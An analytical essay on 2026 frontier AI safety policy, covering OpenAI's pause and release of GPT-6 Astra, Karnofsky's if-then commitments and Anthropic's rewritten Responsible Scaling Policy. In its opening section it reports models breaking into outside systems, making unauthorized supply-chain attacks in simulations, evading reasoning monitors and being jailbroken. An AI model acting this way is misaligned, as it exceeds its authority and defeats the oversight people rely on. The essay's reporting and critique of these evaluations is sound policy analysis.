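- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
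- On 28 August, it restarted a large run that it had paused.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI did slow down, and it estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. But it is unclear how much of the delay came from the framework. The two-week pause followed a separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause was also only partial, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

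OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It was still planning the revision on 18 August, and its September announcements do not mention a finished one. The announcements describe Astra's safeguards in detail, but outsiders had no previously published standard for Critical models to compare them with.

The evidence on those safeguards is mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, although OpenAI had other layers of protection and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In simulations designed to tempt the models, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

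OpenAI also found that, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Different tests can give different results, but AISI's finding makes it harder to accept OpenAI's judgement that Astra would stay within its instructions.

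The independent evidence for the Critical rating itself is better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes an attack on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI considered this support for the rating, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the experiment can't show whether OpenAI was right to consider those safeguards sufficient.

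OpenAI slowed down without any promise that its competitors would. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in the same month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI did not invoke its exception in its Astra announcements. But a company can accept a delay of a few weeks much more easily than one of a year, especially when it expects to release the product afterwards.

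### Publishing early and revising often

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should publish imperfect commitments early and improve them through use, as they do with products. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that might damage a reactor's core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators can measure effects chosen in advance. The possible harms from AI are much broader, and many would come from models that nobody has built yet, so there are no past accidents to count. He thought AI risk management could take decades to mature, and that trying out rough rules might be the fastest way to learn how to write better ones.

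Governments can't revise laws so easily, because every change means another political fight. Karnofsky suggested they could require companies to publish risk management practices with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. They could also create expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over actual or imminent harm.

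Simeon Campos had made the opposing case in 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Under established risk management standards, a company should state how much risk it considers acceptable and search systematically for ways its product could cause harm. Campos argued that the new policies did neither and that calling them responsible was misleading.

Karnofsky did not deny that the commitments were vague. He replied to critics that without vague commitments, companies would probably do very little until the risks were clearer, rather than produce rigorous ones. He wanted critics to ask how often a company revised its policy and whether it resolved the open questions it had listed. The companies were doing poorly even by that test, since he found few public revisions by December 2024.

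This is a good argument for publishing early but a weaker one for staying vague. Karnofsky's own weapons tripwire specifies a budget, a level of education and a chance of success, and he didn't need decades of research to write it. The comparison with products is also limited, because customers soon notice when a product fails, while a weak safeguard may seem adequate until someone gets around it.

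Companies can also revise their policies to require less of themselves. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework paid much more attention to models acting against their developers' wishes. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the first but "totally inadequate", partly because it did not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The revision also removed persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires, from the dangers OpenAI tracks under the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause.

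### From company policy to law

In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched how voluntary commitments might become law. More institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years. Formal standards and outside audits would then become more important. From about two years on, policymakers could base regulation on commitments that had proved practical.

The spread of frameworks among companies roughly fits this timeline. Twelve companies had them by early 2026, up from three when he wrote, although sixteen had promised at Seoul to have them by about early 2025. Outside evaluators gained closer access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. These evaluators can publish their findings, though the companies can redact some information.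 But the arrangements are voluntary, and an evaluator who finds a safeguard inadequate cannot stop a release.

Legislation came sooner than Karnofsky had suggested, but it required less. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine. The law does not prescribe safeguards or specify when a company must pause, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. This is close to Karnofsky's suggestion of compelling publication while leaving the details to companies. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar.

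The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to a duty to delay. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But signing is voluntary, and because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, the code has no fixed tripwire that would force a pause.

A company's voluntary policy can still go further than the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it met the Californian and European rules. There it applied only the relevant parts of its older Preparedness Framework, which it said also covered internal practices beyond current legal requirements.

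It is hard to show that Karnofsky's paper influenced any of these laws. The 2023 paper from which he took the term, METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy all came earlier, and lawmakers could have taken the idea from any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term, which shows how far the idea had spread but not where the report's writers found it. Even a citation there, or in California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy, would show only that the writers knew the paper. There is a personal connection to a later Carnegie report on California's law, *Trust but Verify*, whose co-author Jon Bateman had helped Karnofsky draft and publish the 2024 paper.

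## Karnofsky at Anthropic and the 2026 rewriting of its safety policy

Karnofsky's last Carnegie article on AI risk appeared on 6 January 2025, and he joined Anthropic full-time the same month. By his own account, he had begun spending a lot of time advising the company on its RSP about a year after it adopted the policy in September 2023. That was around the time of his first paper on if-then commitments. For roughly four months, he was therefore recommending such policies to Carnegie's readers while helping Anthropic carry out and improve its own. Besides the marriage and financial exposure he disclosed, he had a professional stake in the idea and practical knowledge of it that few outsiders could match.

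At Anthropic, Karnofsky advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the safety policy. In February 2025, about a month after the Carnegie series ended, he began pushing for a fundamental revision of the policy. Anthropic published version 3.0 a year later, on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had led the work, wrote that he took "significant responsibility" for the change.

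### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed that language from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide measures but does not commit to following them alone.

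The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
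| Novel chemical or biological weapons: replacing scarce, world-leading expertise | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security strong enough to stop states |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: systems that could plausibly sabotage important work | Publish the models' capabilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
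| Automated research: replacing or dramatically speeding up top research teams | Security research, records of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behavior and outside review | A strong argument covering attacks by states, misuse by the company's own staff and dangerous goals in the models |

The safeguards in the first row are already in place. The gap between plan and recommendation is widest in the last row. Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even its chief executive could not easily get around the rules on using the models, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard itself before going ahead.

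The policy relies mainly on public reporting rather than the threat of a pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for improving safety, and Anthropic reports on whether it has met them. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If the danger across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar dangers, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

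Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that cross the automated research threshold. The first is when it has a clear lead and no competitor is about to build such a model. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one competitor that can't make that argument. Karnofsky thought these clauses mainly signaled intentions and would do little good or harm. Version 3.1, released in April, added that Anthropic might also consider pausing in other circumstances.

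Later revisions both strengthened and weakened the oversight rules. At the end of April, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky starts with the safeguards the old policy would have required next. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in detail, but staff generally understood them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could be ready by then only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited RAND's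 judgement that the strongest level of security, meant to withstand the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

The prospect of a pause also affected how the company judged its models, because declaring that one had crossed a higher threshold could badly damage the business. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but his admission is still serious because if-then commitments depend on honest reports of whether the "if" has come true, and those reports usually come from people who work for the company that would have to stop.

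Anthropic could have relieved some of this pressure by letting outsiders make the judgement. Karnofsky wanted outside reviews but was reluctant to require them before models became extremely capable. Hardly anyone had experience with such reviews, and an unreasonable reviewer with access to secrets could harm the company in ways it could not easily rebut in public. Independent reviewers were also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees had friends in AI safety organizations and might become major donors to them.

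Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would do much good. Some competitors were not far behind and would treat it as an opportunity. Because of the grey zone, Anthropic could not prove to outsiders that the danger justified stopping, so it would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He compared the situation to a race in which an offer of a draw is most credible from whoever is ahead. He thought Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone, and had written a private document on when that would be the case, but he had little confidence that he could define those circumstances well enough for a promise.

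The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a careful company that stops leaves careless ones to set the pace. Karnofsky did not see the race as a coordination problem, since he expected some companies to take advantage of any pause. If he is right, promises between companies won't achieve much, and regulation is the remaining option. He agreed that the matter could not be left to the companies. One commenter wished he had made this point more prominently, and another wanted Anthropic to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

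Finally, Karnofsky concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks had been such a goal. The ASL-4 goals left staff choosing between long shots and gradual improvements, in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compared this to running five kilometers, where trying for a personal record produces a better time than trying for a world record. A Roadmap might therefore get more work out of people, but a company can meet every goal it considers achievable while the risk remains unacceptable. Karnofsky did not think either version of the policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

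### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Karnofsky's formula for if-then commitments in his September 2024 Carnegie paper includes a promise to delay "if needed". After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, one critic quoted this against him, saying it would be strange if the promise had meant delaying only when other companies did too. Karnofsky answered that in all his writing on if-then commitments he had expected them to work through government policy, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses.

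He is right that the paper anticipates regulation and offers a sample escape clause. But an escape clause is an exception to a duty, so a reader would expect the company to delay until the exception applied. Version 3.0 contains such a duty only in the two situations that depend on competitors. By Karnofsky's own definition, most of the new policy does not consist of if-then commitments.

Anthropic's earlier policies also had escape clauses. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The October 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is now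 willing to cross such a threshold first. Under the 2024 clause, it could argue that it was adding little to a danger another developer had created.

The case against Anthropic is stronger than the case against Karnofsky personally. In its original policy, the company promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its safeguards fell behind. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He says Karnofsky was an exception and had always described it to him as a weaker kind of commitment.

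Hubinger has since argued that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Mowshowitz and Habryka find this unconvincing. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but was surprised by how few specific accounts he had seen of who promised what to whom.

Some critics go further and argue that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that he couldn't rewrite it at any time, because the revision took a year of hard work. But an earlier change was easier to make. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The company argued that misuse of its models in weapons development was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from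 theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be correct, but Anthropic still narrowed the requirement just before having to meet it, and it alone decided which parts of the old policy were hard to change.

### Honesty and lost trust

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such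 a structured way, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguards.

Several of their concerns remain. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and a report in which it admits to high risk will not cause the same alarm as a pause. Other companies might drop their own promises without adding any transparency. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They add that if collective action is the problem, the company should also push harder for regulation.

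Mowshowitz agrees that it was better for Anthropic to admit in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder to reach, including those between companies and governments. In his view, Anthropic now has only statements of intent, and its experiment in governing itself is over. This goes too far, since the company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards and publish Risk Reports. He is right that nothing in the policy would force Anthropic to accept a long and costly delay while a careless rival is close. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

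In October 2026, Anthropic filed the documents for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from them that the company would not slow the leading edge of AI development on its own. He also found that its central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this plan failed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI improving AI.

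### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

In December 2024, Karnofsky had proposed a tripwire for AI that could do the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or that dramatically sped up progress in some other way. Anthropic's general description of its threshold is much the same, but the company has repeatedly changed how it decides whether a model has reached it:

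- From March 2025, it had two thresholds. One was full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, and the other was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of scaling.
- In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced them with a single test, whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one.
- Since July 2026, version 3.4 has offered two ways to meet the threshold. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

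A doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the rate, it would be about 81-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The threshold would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown that had other causes. Anthropic added this clarification in July and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

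The July version is closest to Karnofsky's wording, since it covers both replacing researchers and speeding up progress. But speedups are hard to measure. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was poor evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

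Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

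METR published a broader study the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

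Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep it secret, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence is most open to interpretation.

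On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing to investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change from the company's wording eight days earlier, when it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the new determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The filing does not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration.

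Acting on a forecast makes sense here. Benchmark scores measure research that has already happened, so by the time they confirm a doubling, the company may have been working at the faster pace for months. Karnofsky's safety buffer had the same purpose. The difference lies in what follows. At this threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
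- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own models;
- test systematically how its models behave and whether its testing methods can miss problems;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, put together;
- report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

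The policy itself sets no deadlines for these measures, and none of them requires a pause. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads also covers a model it will soon develop, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build such a model. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, crossing the corresponding threshold would have required a pause or slowdown unless Anthropic could protect its model weights from states. The old threshold concerned what a model could do, so a forecast might not have triggered it. Even so, the rewriting may have spared Anthropic a very costly decision within nine months.

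Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models if honesty did not force it to stop. Anthropic did declare the threshold met when it could have waited for more data, but this is weak evidence that the new policy made it more candid. The declaration came five days after METR's findings, in a document for investors, and misleading investors can get a company into legal trouble. METR also thought that the August report, written under the new policy, had understated the acceleration.
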